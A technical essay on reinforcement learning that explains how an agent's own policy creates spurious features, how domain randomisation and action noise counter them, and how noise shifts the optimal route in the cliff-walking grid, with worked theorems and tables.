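# Domain randomisation and injected noise against spurious features in simulator-trained agents, and how noise changes the optimal policy

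## Background: simulators, policies and spurious features

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. Much of this training takes place in simulators, where an agent can do well for the wrong reasons. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates this with an imagined office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. The robot can reach the coffee machine through a short corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, and it normally takes the corridor when asked for coffee. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee.

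During training, the robot entered the printer room only to make copies, so its location predicted the right action as well as the order did, and it stopped using the order once inside. Location here is a spurious feature, an observed quantity that predicts reward or the right action in training without causing it, so the link can fail elsewhere. A common remedy is to add randomness to training, so that the robot is sometimes in the printer room with an order for coffee. But randomness also changes the task, and enough of it can change which behaviour is best.

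### States, policies and trajectories

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The office robot's state would have to include its location and the current order.

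A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action $a$ from what it observes of the state $s$. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and it may change if the transition rule or the reward function changes.

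A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, give the standard formula for its probability:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The episode starts in some state $s_0$, and then the agent's choice and the simulator's response alternate for $T$ steps. When the agent trains on its own behaviour, this formula determines the trajectory distribution, which is how often each sequence of states and actions occurs in the training data. A route that the policy almost never chooses is therefore very rare in the data, even though the simulator allows it. One example is going through the printer room on a coffee order. Suau and colleagues call acting well on such a route out-of-trajectory generalisation.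 They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of coping with something new, such as a wet floor or a request for a glass of water, because the route through the printer room was already available during training.

### Neural networks, PPO and DQN

For a very small task, a program can keep a table with a separate entry for each state. "Printer room, coffee order" and "printer room, copy order" are then two entries, and learning about one doesn't change the other. Most tasks have far too many states for a table, so designers use function approximation instead. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, takes the observed variables as input and outputs action probabilities or estimates of value. Experience in one state then also changes the output in similar states. This sharing makes large tasks feasible, but it also allows the network to ignore any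 variable that adds nothing in the current data. Suau and colleagues expect this to be a problem mostly late in training, when the agent has settled on one policy and the data consists of the same few trajectories. The network can then stop using a variable that it needed under earlier policies.

How quickly the data narrow depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy methods learn only from data gathered by the current policy, while off-policy methods also learn from data gathered by other policies. The experiments repeatedly use one algorithm of each type.

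*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. In each round, the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps. PPO estimates the advantage of every action taken, which is how much better the action turned out than the expected result from that state. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the rest. To prevent harmfully large policy changes, it removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. The updated policy then gathers a fresh batch. Exploration comes from the policy's randomness, which designers can help maintain with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours spreading probability over several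 actions.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is off-policy. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to play video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and each update moves that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

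where $s'$ is the next state. While gathering data the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability it picks at random; in the Atari experiments that probability fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The transitions go into a replay memory, which held the latest million frames, and the updates draw random samples from it. An update can therefore use a transition that an older and clumsier policy produced.

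Mnih and colleagues adopted the replay memory partly because of a feedback loop in on-policy learning. If the current best action is to move left, samples from the left side of the screen will dominate the next round of training. They worried that learning might get stuck or diverge as a result. The same narrowing of the training data also lets the office robot's location stand in for its order.

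### Two origins of a spurious feature

Sometimes the correlation comes from how the designer built the environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. More exploration during training would not have separated the coin from the end of the level, because no training level had a coin anywhere else. The levels had to change, but a fairly small change was enough. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it.

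The office robot is different because the correlation comes only from its own policy. The robot could go through the printer room to fetch coffee, but its policy uses that route only for copy orders. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, in which the agent's policy creates a spurious correlation between later observations (where the agent is) and earlier ones (what somebody asked for).

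More varied behaviour in the same building can help here. Suppose coffee and copy orders are equally common, and noise diverts one coffee trip in ten through the printer room. One printer-room visit in eleven is then for a coffee order, and a policy that ignores the order fails on every such visit. Training on these failures pushes the network to retain information about the order, but only weakly, and less noise would make the effect weaker.

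### From noisy sensors to randomised physics

Designers can add randomness to a simulator in two broad ways. Injected stochasticity is random noise added at each step to the agent's actions or to the simulator's transitions. In domain randomisation, the designer trains the agent on many versions of the simulator with randomly drawn appearance, physics or starting conditions, instead of on one nominal simulator set to the designer's best estimates.

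Domain randomisation and injected noise both grew out of robotics, where trial and error on hardware is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment that needed 65 hours to evolve collision-free navigation on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. A simulator is much faster, but a controller can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. Roboticists call the resulting mismatch the reality gap.

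In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether noise in a simulator narrows the gap between simulated and real behaviour. They built a simulator from measurements of a real Khepera robot and used it to evolve small neural-network controllers, with a score serving as the reward. For each of two tasks, they made five runs without noise, five with the noise level measured on the robot, and five with double that level. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and rated how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

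| Average match, simulation to reality | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The averages are weak evidence because they come from subjective marks on only five runs each. The individual failures are more informative. One controller from the noise-free simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the controller was blind on one side, it hit things. One light-seeking controller, by contrast, had come to rely on the noise that was meant to make it robust. When it faced the lamp, both light sensors read just below the level that would drive it forward, and only the doubled noise raised them above that level together. With ordinary noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and made almost no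 progress.

Jakobi concluded that noise present in every trial is itself a reliable feature of the simulator, so designers should vary the simulator between trials as well as within them. Features modelled on reality need a little variation to cover measurement error, while arbitrary features must vary so much that controllers can succeed only by ignoring them. In one test, a Khepera robot had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone on and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator drew the corridor's width from a range of 13 to 23 centimetres and varied its length and the robot's starting angle. It did not model the opening behind the robot at the junction, where the sensors returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others. Controllers that did reliably well under these conditions also worked on the real robot.

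This was already domain randomisation in substance. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied it to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects on a table from simulated pictures with random and deliberately unrealistic textures, random lights and camera positions, and up to ten distracting objects. On photographs of real objects, its average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The network was a detector and had no policy, so its outputs did not affect which picture came next. The result therefore applies to correlations that a simulator's designer introduces, not to those that an agent creates.

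Dynamics randomisation applies the method to physical quantities such as mass, friction, delay and motor strength. Some of this work preceded the work on images. Tobin and colleagues credit an earlier robot that learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and delays. Peng and colleagues went much further, randomising 95 quantities for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020) found that domain randomisation was the most widely used way of moving a learned policy from simulator to robot. He and Xu (2026) report in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that the randomisation ranges are still largely empirical.

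The method has also spread to software agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes training tool-using agents with noisy text instead of sensor noise, and temporary software service faults instead of mismatched motors. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) varies the simulated search engine's behaviour between queries so that the agent relies less on the simulator's quirks and more on checking what it finds.

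### Where randomness can enter

The trajectory formula has one factor for the agent and one for the simulator. Randomness can act on either, and its effect on the task depends on where it is added.

- Behaviour used only to gather data. DQN's random actions widen the replay memory, but its update still assumes the best available action at the next step. In principle the agent learns the best policy for the undisturbed task, from more varied data.
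- The policy being optimised. PPO judges each action by what follows under a policy that is itself partly random, so an action that pays off only if no slip comes after it will score badly for as long as the policy keeps slipping. The agent can reduce this randomness as it learns, unless an entropy bonus holds it up.
- The simulator's transitions. Action noise $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the simulator replaces the chosen action with one drawn uniformly from the whole set $\mathcal{A}$. The transition rule becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} p(s' \mid s,a')$. This is a different Markov decision process, and no amount of learning makes the noise go away.
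- Simulator parameters fixed for an episode. The simulator draws a friction coefficient or a coin position at the start and holds it until the end. The agent now maximises its average return over all the draws. With a memory, it can use the first few steps to infer which version it is in and adapt; without one, it has much less to go on.

Experiments often mix these. Peng and colleagues kept masses and damping constant within an episode but varied the time between actions and the observation noise at every step. Suau and colleagues raised the exploration rate for DQN, but for PPO they had the environment override the agent's actions, because an entropy bonus does not guarantee a fixed rate of exploration. Only the PPO agent therefore trained on an altered task.

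The office robot example shows why that matters. Suppose the corridor route takes 20 steps and the printer-room route 30, and that a robot that finds the corridor blocked wastes 20 steps before it can start on the longer route. If the simulator blocks the corridor at random with probability $q$, trying the corridor first takes $20 + 30q$ steps on average. Once $q$ exceeds one third, the robot does better to go through the printer room every time. A robot trained this way would have an incentive to read its orders, but it would also take the longer route in an office where the corridor is nearly always clear. Suau and colleagues acknowledge such a limit on useful noise and give the example of cliff walking, a textbook grid problem in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. For any source of randomness in training, we therefore need to ask when it removes the agent's reliance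 on a spurious feature and when it changes which behaviour is best.

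## Formal account of how a policy creates a spurious feature

Suau and colleagues study the office robot's mistake in a small grid world, the Frozen T-Maze, where an agent can also learn to rely on its location instead of an instruction. The maze is simple enough to analyse completely, and they use it as the running example for their definitions and proofs.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left of the maze, where it receives a signal that is either green or purple. A green goal and a purple goal lie at the far right. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each time step, so its best strategy is to take a shortest route to the matching goal. It observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. It can remember past observations, and it seems to need to, because nothing at the far end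 of the maze shows which goal gives +1.

Early in training the agent wanders and can end up in almost any cell after either signal. Its location is then only weakly related to the colour, so an agent that forgot the colour would often pick the wrong goal.

Later the agent finds shortest routes. Suppose that after a green signal it moves up and follows an upper path to the green goal, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows a lower path to the purple goal. The two paths share no cells after the start, so from the first move on, the agent is on the upper path only in green episodes and on the lower path only in purple ones. The rule "from the upper path go to the green goal, from the lower path go to the purple goal" now earns exactly as much reward as a rule based on the remembered colour.

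This depends on which shortest routes the agent chooses, because the maze has more than one for each colour. If the routes overlapped, the agent would have to remember the colour at least until they separated.

The maze gets its name from a patch of ice that Suau and colleagues add for testing. The ice carries the agent between the upper and lower paths, a move it could also make in the ordinary maze by going up or down twice. An agent that slides to the lower path after a green signal and relies only on its location continues to the purple goal and loses a point. Suau and colleagues found that their PPO agents failed on the ice after settling on fixed routes.

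### Which variables the agent needs

For the formal account, a state is a list of variables. The T-Maze state at time $t$ is the whole history of locations, signals and actions,

$$s_t = \langle l_0, x_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, l_t, x_t \rangle,$$

because the current observation doesn't include the colour. (After the start, the signal variable $x_t$ has only a dummy value.) A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. States that agree on all the kept variables look identical under $\Phi$, and together they form an equivalence class, written $\{s\}^\Phi$.

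Dropping variables does no harm if the representation is Markov. This requires two conditions to hold for every action $a$, every pair of states $s$ and $u$ in the same class, and every class $C$ that could come next:

$$R(s,a)=R(u,a)$$

$$\sum_{s'\in C}T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}T(s'\mid u,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $T$ the transition rule. For any given action, all states in a class must give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each next class. In the T-Maze, the starting colour together with the current location, $\langle x_0, l_t\rangle$, meets both conditions. This pair is also minimal, meaning that neither variable can be removed. The agent needs the colour to predict the reward at a goal and the location to predict where a move will take it.

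A π-Markov representation has to meet the same conditions only in the states that a policy $\pi$ visits, and only for actions that $\pi$ takes there with positive probability. A policy that always stays at the start needs no variables, because the same thing happens at every step. Under the policy with two separate paths, location alone is enough from the first move onwards. An agent that reaches the green goal at step 8 must have received the green signal, so its reward there is always +1. An agent that moved at random could arrive there after either signal, so predicting its reward would require both location and signal.

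### Policy confounding and Theorem 1

Location predicts the reward in the data from the two-path policy, but moving the agent to another cell wouldn't change the colour it had seen. Causal inference has a notation for this difference, the do-operator. Conditioning on a location means looking at the cases in which the agent got there by following its policy, while $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means putting it there by intervention. Suau and colleagues let the intervention range over every state in the equivalence class, including states the policy never visits. For the two-path policy $\pi^*$ this gives

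$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8=\text{green goal})=+1, \qquad R^{\pi^*}(\mathrm{do}(L_8=\text{green goal}))=\pm 1,$$

because an agent placed on the green goal could have received either signal.

By their definition, a policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these inequalities holds:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

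A confounder is usually a common cause of two correlated things. The colour fits that description because it determines which goal gives the reward and, through the first action, where the agent later stands. But the colour affects the agent's location only because the policy makes the agent's path depend on the colour. If the agent chose its path without regard to the colour, its location along the way would carry no information about the colour. Suau and colleagues therefore attribute the confounding to the policy.

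Let $\Phi^*$ be a minimal Markov representation. By their Theorem 1, if a policy $\pi$ has a $\pi$-Markov representation that, in at least one state, uses only a proper subset of the variables in $\Phi^*$, then $\pi$ confounds that smaller representation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the smaller representation is free of confounding. Then its predictions are the same under intervention as under the policy. Since an intervention covers every state in a class, these predictions also hold for unvisited states. All states in a class therefore give the same reward for the same action, which is the first Markov condition. The same reasoning applied to transitions gives the second. The smaller representation would then be Markov without qualification. This contradicts the minimality of $\Phi^*$, which implies that no representation with fewer of its variables can be Markov.

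The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem shows that whenever a policy allows the agent to drop a variable that the task requires, the remaining variables predict correctly only because of which states the agent visits under that policy. This rules out the more reassuring interpretation that the agent has found a more compact description of the task.

The two-path policy is still optimal in the ordinary maze, and Suau and colleagues point out that such habits can be useful when memory, computing power or data are scarce.

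### Why a policy that tries more actions needs more variables

The formal case for noise comes from a lemma in the paper's appendix. The support of a policy in a given state is the set of actions it takes there with positive probability. Let $\pi_1$ be a broad policy and $\pi_2$ a narrow one, such that in every state they both visit, the support of $\pi_2$ lies within that of $\pi_1$:

$$\mathrm{supp}(\pi_2(\cdot\mid s_t)) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s_t))$$

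Both start from the same place, and the broad policy could take any action that the narrow one takes. Step by step, then, every trajectory that is possible under $\pi_2$ is also possible under $\pi_1$, so the broad policy visits at least the same states. Now take a representation that is sufficient for $\pi_1$. Its two conditions hold throughout the larger set of states and actions, and therefore in the smaller set too. The narrow policy never needs more variables than the broad one, and in the T-Maze it needs fewer. (Suau and colleagues also assert a converse, that if one policy's states all lie within another's, its actions must as well. That fails when two actions have the same effect, but the lemma doesn't depend on it.)

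Action noise makes the support as broad as possible because the simulator executes every action with probability at least $\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|$ under any policy. Every state that some sequence of actions can reach therefore has a nonzero probability of occurring in training. In the T-Maze, these states include the lower path after a green signal, so location alone is no longer π-Markov and the agent also needs the signal's colour.

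The lemma applies only to variety that actions can produce, so it does not help with correlations built into the levels, as in CoinRun.

A more serious limitation is that the argument does not depend on the size of $\varepsilon$. Noise on one action in a million breaks the π-Markov property just as much as noise on one in five. Most agents with discrete actions don't even need added noise for this, because their policy networks usually end in a softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero. Strictly, then, location alone is never π-Markov for such an agent, yet the PPO agents in the T-Maze still learned the habit. Suau's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as generalising to trajectories that the agent "never (or only rarely) takes". The π-Markov definition covers trajectories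 the agent never takes, but those it rarely takes also matter in practice, and for them we have to count visits.

### How often the shortcut fails

A network that ignores a variable has to give a single answer for all the states it can no longer tell apart. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, defines the value of such a group of states as an average over visits:

$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = \sum_{s'\in\{s\}^\Phi} \frac{d^\pi(s')}{\sum_{u\in\{s\}^\Phi} d^\pi(u)}\, V^\pi(s')$$

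Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. Suppose the shortcut gives the wrong action on a share $q$ of the visits to such a group, and each mistake lowers the return by $\Delta$. The shortcut's expected loss per visit is then $q\Delta$. Any $q$ above zero makes the shortcut strictly worse than remembering, but when $q$ is small the learner gains little by dropping it.

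This example, based on the T-Maze, uses invented numbers to give a sense of scale. The two colours are equally common, and the agent has four actions. It crosses from one path to the other only if it makes two particular wrong moves in a row, which could begin at any of six places along the path. Each wrong move has probability $\varepsilon/4$, so the share of visits to the lower path that follow a green signal is roughly $q = 6(\varepsilon/4)^2$. On those visits, an agent that relies on location ends at the purple goal and scores −1. An agent that remembers the colour turns back, takes four extra steps and scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Remembering the colour therefore increases the score by 1.6 on each of those visits and by $1.6q$ on average.

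| Action noise $\varepsilon$ | Misleading share $q$ | Average gain from remembering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.38% | 0.006 |
| 2% | 0.015% | 0.00024 |

For comparison, the penalty for one wasted step is 0.1. Reducing the noise tenfold reduces the incentive to remember a hundredfold, because two slips have to coincide.

Rare events are also spread unevenly across batches. In the experiments by Suau and colleagues, PPO gathered 128 steps between updates, or about sixteen episodes if each takes eight steps. With the invented numbers and 20% noise, nearly four batches in five would contain no crossing. With 2% noise, only about one batch in 400 would contain one. Suau notes that in practice the samples in a batch for a given representation often all come from a single underlying state. Such a batch contains no evidence that the ignored variable matters. He argues that the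 advantage estimates in policy-gradient methods give rare samples more weight, but a sample has no effect unless it appears in the batch.

The misleading share also falls as the agent improves. Suau measured this in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent collects a key near one end and takes it to a door at the other. An agent at the door end usually has the key, so location can stand in for having it. When the agent chose the better of its two actions half the time, which amounts to moving at random, it lacked the key on 16.8% of its visits to the last cell, so location was already a correct guide on more than four visits in five before any learning. The share of visits without the key fell to 1.8% when the agent chose the better action 70% of the time, to 0.3% at 80%, and to almost nothing at 90%.

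Value estimates also depend on how often the policy visits each state. The usual error measure, set out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), weights the squared error in each state by the probability of visiting it. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) shows how this can go wrong in a problem with four states and two actions, L and R. The best policy is RRLL, which means R in the first two states and L in the others. Policy iteration starts from RRRR, which spends only about 1.2% of its time in the first two states. A value function fitted with those weights is so inaccurate there that it ranks the two states in the wrong order. The policy that looks best under this estimate is LLLL, which produces the mirror-image error and leads back to RRRR, so the process never reaches RRLL. When all four states are weighted equally, it finds the best policy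 in two rounds.

Tabular representations avoid this trade-off. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2012) notes that, for policy updates, the weighting of states does not matter with a table and matters more as states share more of their representation.

### How rare is too rare?

Work on supervised learning, where a model learns labels from a fixed set of examples, gives more exact results on how the misleading share affects a shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study deliberately easy tasks in which the true feature predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest, a spurious feature agrees with the label on a share $p$ of the examples. A linear classifier could ignore it and lose nothing, but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its error, starts by giving it weight in proportion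 to $2p-1$. Later steps would remove that weight, but by then the errors are small and so are the corrections. For tasks of this kind, the authors prove that the spurious part of the output, relative to the true part, shrinks no more slowly than the order of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

after training time $t$, and they prove a lower bound that also falls only as $1/\ln t$. This is extremely slow, since squaring the training time merely halves the bound. The numerator is about 2.2 when the feature misleads on 10% of examples and 4.6 when it misleads on 1%.

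They also isolated the effect of frequency in image-recognition experiments. They began with a balanced dataset, in which a spurious colour or brightness cue agreed with the label as often as it disagreed. Then they duplicated the examples in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

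In the simplest task that Nagarajan and colleagues study, the only true feature equals the label and is as easy to use as the spurious feature. In the T-Maze, the true feature is harder to use because the agent sees its location at every step but has to remember the colour and combine it with the location. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learn the true feature more slowly when the spurious feature is simpler or more reliable.

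*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for one such case. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit agrees with the label except on a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A small neural network learns the third bit first. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where this bit matches the label, they generate little error, and the true feature stops growing. If $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the examples where the third bit disagrees with the label tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the true rule if that bit were absent.

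Larger misleading shares can rescue the true feature, though 10% was not enough in one of their simulations with 100 inputs. They also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the true feature eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed $\lambda$ between zero and one half. While it is still small, it grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is about 0.40 for a misleading share of 10% and 0.014 for 0.1%, nearly thirty times slower. Even in this favourable case, a network might need far more training than anyone would give it.

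These results support the argument from frequencies, but they don't carry over directly to an agent. The share of misleading examples is fixed in a dataset, but for an agent it falls as the agent commits to its routes. The supervised network also learns the shortcut first, whereas the T-Maze agent needs the colour early on to find the matching goal. The supervised proofs therefore don't cover how the agent's network loses a feature it has already learned.

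### A useless clock becomes sufficient

Suau and colleagues also construct an example, called Watch the Time, in which the shortcut, unlike the one in the T-Maze, uses a variable that the task doesn't require. The agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal worth +1 and loses 0.1 whenever it steps on a pink cell. It observes its location, which is all it needs for the task, and the number of steps since the start.

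But if the start is fixed and both the moves and the policy are deterministic, the agent is in the same cell at step 10 of every episode. The clock then determines the location, so the clock alone is a π-Markov representation. The agent can act optimally by following a fixed list of actions without checking where it is. Researchers have found game-playing agents that similarly read timers or memorise action sequences.

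Theorem 1 as stated doesn't cover this case, because the minimal representation contains only the location, so the clock isn't a subset of its variables. The proof does cover it, because it shows that a π-Markov representation without confounding must be Markov. The clock isn't Markov, since an agent that moved differently could be somewhere else at step 10.

In the T-Maze, it takes much less noise to make the clock unreliable than to make location unreliable. After a single slip, the agent is in the wrong cell for that time, and it stays off schedule unless a later slip cancels the first. With four actions, noise $\varepsilon$ changes the chosen action with probability $3\varepsilon/4$, so about 54% of episodes would contain at least one changed action within ten steps at 10% noise, and about 14% would at 2% noise. In the invented T-Maze example, location was misleading in only 0.38% and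 0.015% of episodes at those noise levels. How much noise an agent needs depends on how many slips it takes to reach a state where the shortcut fails.

### What the theory leaves to experiment

Theorem 1 describes representations that would be sufficient under a given policy, but it doesn't imply that a learning algorithm will find them, so a trained network may not take the shortcut. On the two separate paths, a network that keeps the colour earns the same return as one that drops it, so the reward doesn't favour forgetting. If the network does forget the colour, the cause must be how it learns, such as a bias towards simpler functions or later training overwriting earlier learning. The supervised results make this plausible, but whether it happens could depend on the algorithm, network size and length of training.

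Failure on the ice doesn't settle the question either, since an agent might remember the colour and still act badly in a part of the maze it rarely visits. A more direct test is to change the remembered signal in the trained network's input from green to purple, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much the action probabilities change. Suau and colleagues ran this test on their PPO agents and found that, by the end of training, the colour affected the first move but hardly affected later ones.

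## Exact calculation: how noise changes the best route in cliff walking

In the T-Maze, random slips give the agent a reason to remember the colour, and most of them set it back only a step or two. In cliff walking, a single slip can bring a larger penalty than the rest of the episode. The task is also small enough that we can estimate each route's value at a given noise level and find the level at which the best route changes.

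### Three routes across the grid

The standard textbook version of cliff walking has a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

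Without noise, an agent that avoids the cliff loses one point per step. The shortest route goes up one square, eleven to the right along the cliff's edge, and down one, for a score of −13. Walking one row higher adds a step up and a step down, for a score of −15. The route along the top row scores −17.

### What Q-learning and SARSA learn

The textbook uses this grid to compare two algorithms that keep a table of action values. Q-learning is off-policy and uses the same target as DQN, which assumes the best action at the next step. SARSA is on-policy, and its target is

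$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. (The name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) If $a'$ is a random step off the cliff, the loss enters SARSA's estimate for the square before.

Both agents explore ε-greedily, as DQN does, choosing at random from all four actions with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Q-learning learns the values of the route along the cliff edge but keeps falling off because it still takes random actions. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the textbook's learning curves, Q-learning collects a reward of roughly −50 per episode and SARSA roughly −25.

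Q-learning has nevertheless found the better policy for an agent that never slips. Without random actions, its route would score −13, and SARSA's would score −15 or −17, depending on which row it follows.

### The level at which the best route changes

The rules of the grid give a first-order estimate of how much noise it takes for the edge route to stop being the best. This estimate, which does not come from the textbook, keeps terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ and drops smaller ones.

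On the edge route the agent crosses ten squares that lie directly above the cliff. On each of them it moves down by accident with probability $\varepsilon/4$. The fall costs 100 points plus the steps the agent has wasted, which range from 2 at the near end of the cliff to 11 at the far end, so the average cost is about 106. The expected loss is

$$10 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times 106.5 \approx 266\,\varepsilon.$$

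The start square also borders the cliff, but every route begins there, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

On the route one row higher, a single slip cannot cause a fall. That route loses 2 more points but avoids the loss of $266\varepsilon$, so it is better when $266\varepsilon > 2$, or when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.75%. Counting the steps wasted by harmless slips barely changes this threshold.

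The top row becomes the best route only at a much higher noise level. To fall from the middle route, the agent has to slip down once and then again before it can step back up. Each slip has probability $\varepsilon/4$, so the expected loss is about $10 \times (\varepsilon/4)^2 \times 108$, or $68\varepsilon^2$. This exceeds the 2 extra points lost on the top row only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 17%. The approximation is rougher at that level, and counting the extra time that slips keep the agent near the edge would lower the figure slightly.

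| Action noise $\varepsilon$ | Edge route | One row higher | Top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.0 | −15.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.5% | −14.3 | −15.0 | −17.0 |
| 1% | −15.7 | −15.0 | −17.0 |
| 10% | −39.6 | −15.7 | −17.0 |
| 20% | −66.3 | −17.7 | −17.1 |

These scores leave out losses that are similar on all three routes. At high noise, they also make the edge route look better than it is, because they exclude the chance of falling again.

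The textbook's result for Q-learning provides a check on the estimate. At 10% noise, the table gives the edge route about −40, while Q-learning scored −50. Most of the gap comes from repeated falls and from slips at the start. Including the start, the agent has to leave eleven risky squares, and it gets past all of them with probability $0.975^{11}$, or about 76%. It has to keep trying until it succeeds, so it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average and loses 32 points. The successful crossing, the failed attempts and the harmless slips take another 16 or 17 steps at one point each, which brings the total close to −49.

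### A general condition

The same comparison works for any two policies. Let $G_A$ be the return of policy $A$ without noise. Let $D_A$ be its exposure to harm, found by taking each state along its path, working out how much the agent would lose on average by making one uniformly random move there before resuming the policy, and adding up these losses. For small $\varepsilon$ the return under noise is about $G_A - \varepsilon D_A$. A policy $B$ with a lower noise-free return overtakes $A$ when

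$$\varepsilon\,(D_A - D_B) > G_A - G_B.$$

Noise therefore changes the best policy once the noise level times the difference in exposure exceeds the difference in noise-free return. The office robot faced the same trade-off, since the printer-room route took 10 more steps but avoided an expected loss of $30q$.

The noise level at which the best route changes depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If a fall in the textbook grid carried a 50-point penalty, the edge route would remain the best until noise reached about 1.4%. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* has an example with a much higher threshold. From its starting state, an agent can go right or up. Going up is quicker but leads to a state where random moves are very dangerous.

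| | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, any exploration rate | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 7.90 | 9.27 |

Interpolating between the last two rows puts the change at about 14%.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define a similar measure of exposure for a single state. Their $L(s)$ is the loss from taking one action from a random policy and then acting optimally. On the edge squares of the textbook grid it is about 28 points, and one row higher it is 1. They prove that the best policy for an agent with a fixed share $\alpha$ of random actions falls short of the noise-free optimum by at most

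$$\frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the largest value of $L(s)$ anywhere in the task. The bound is pessimistic because it charges for the most dangerous state at every step, whereas an agent can often walk around that state.

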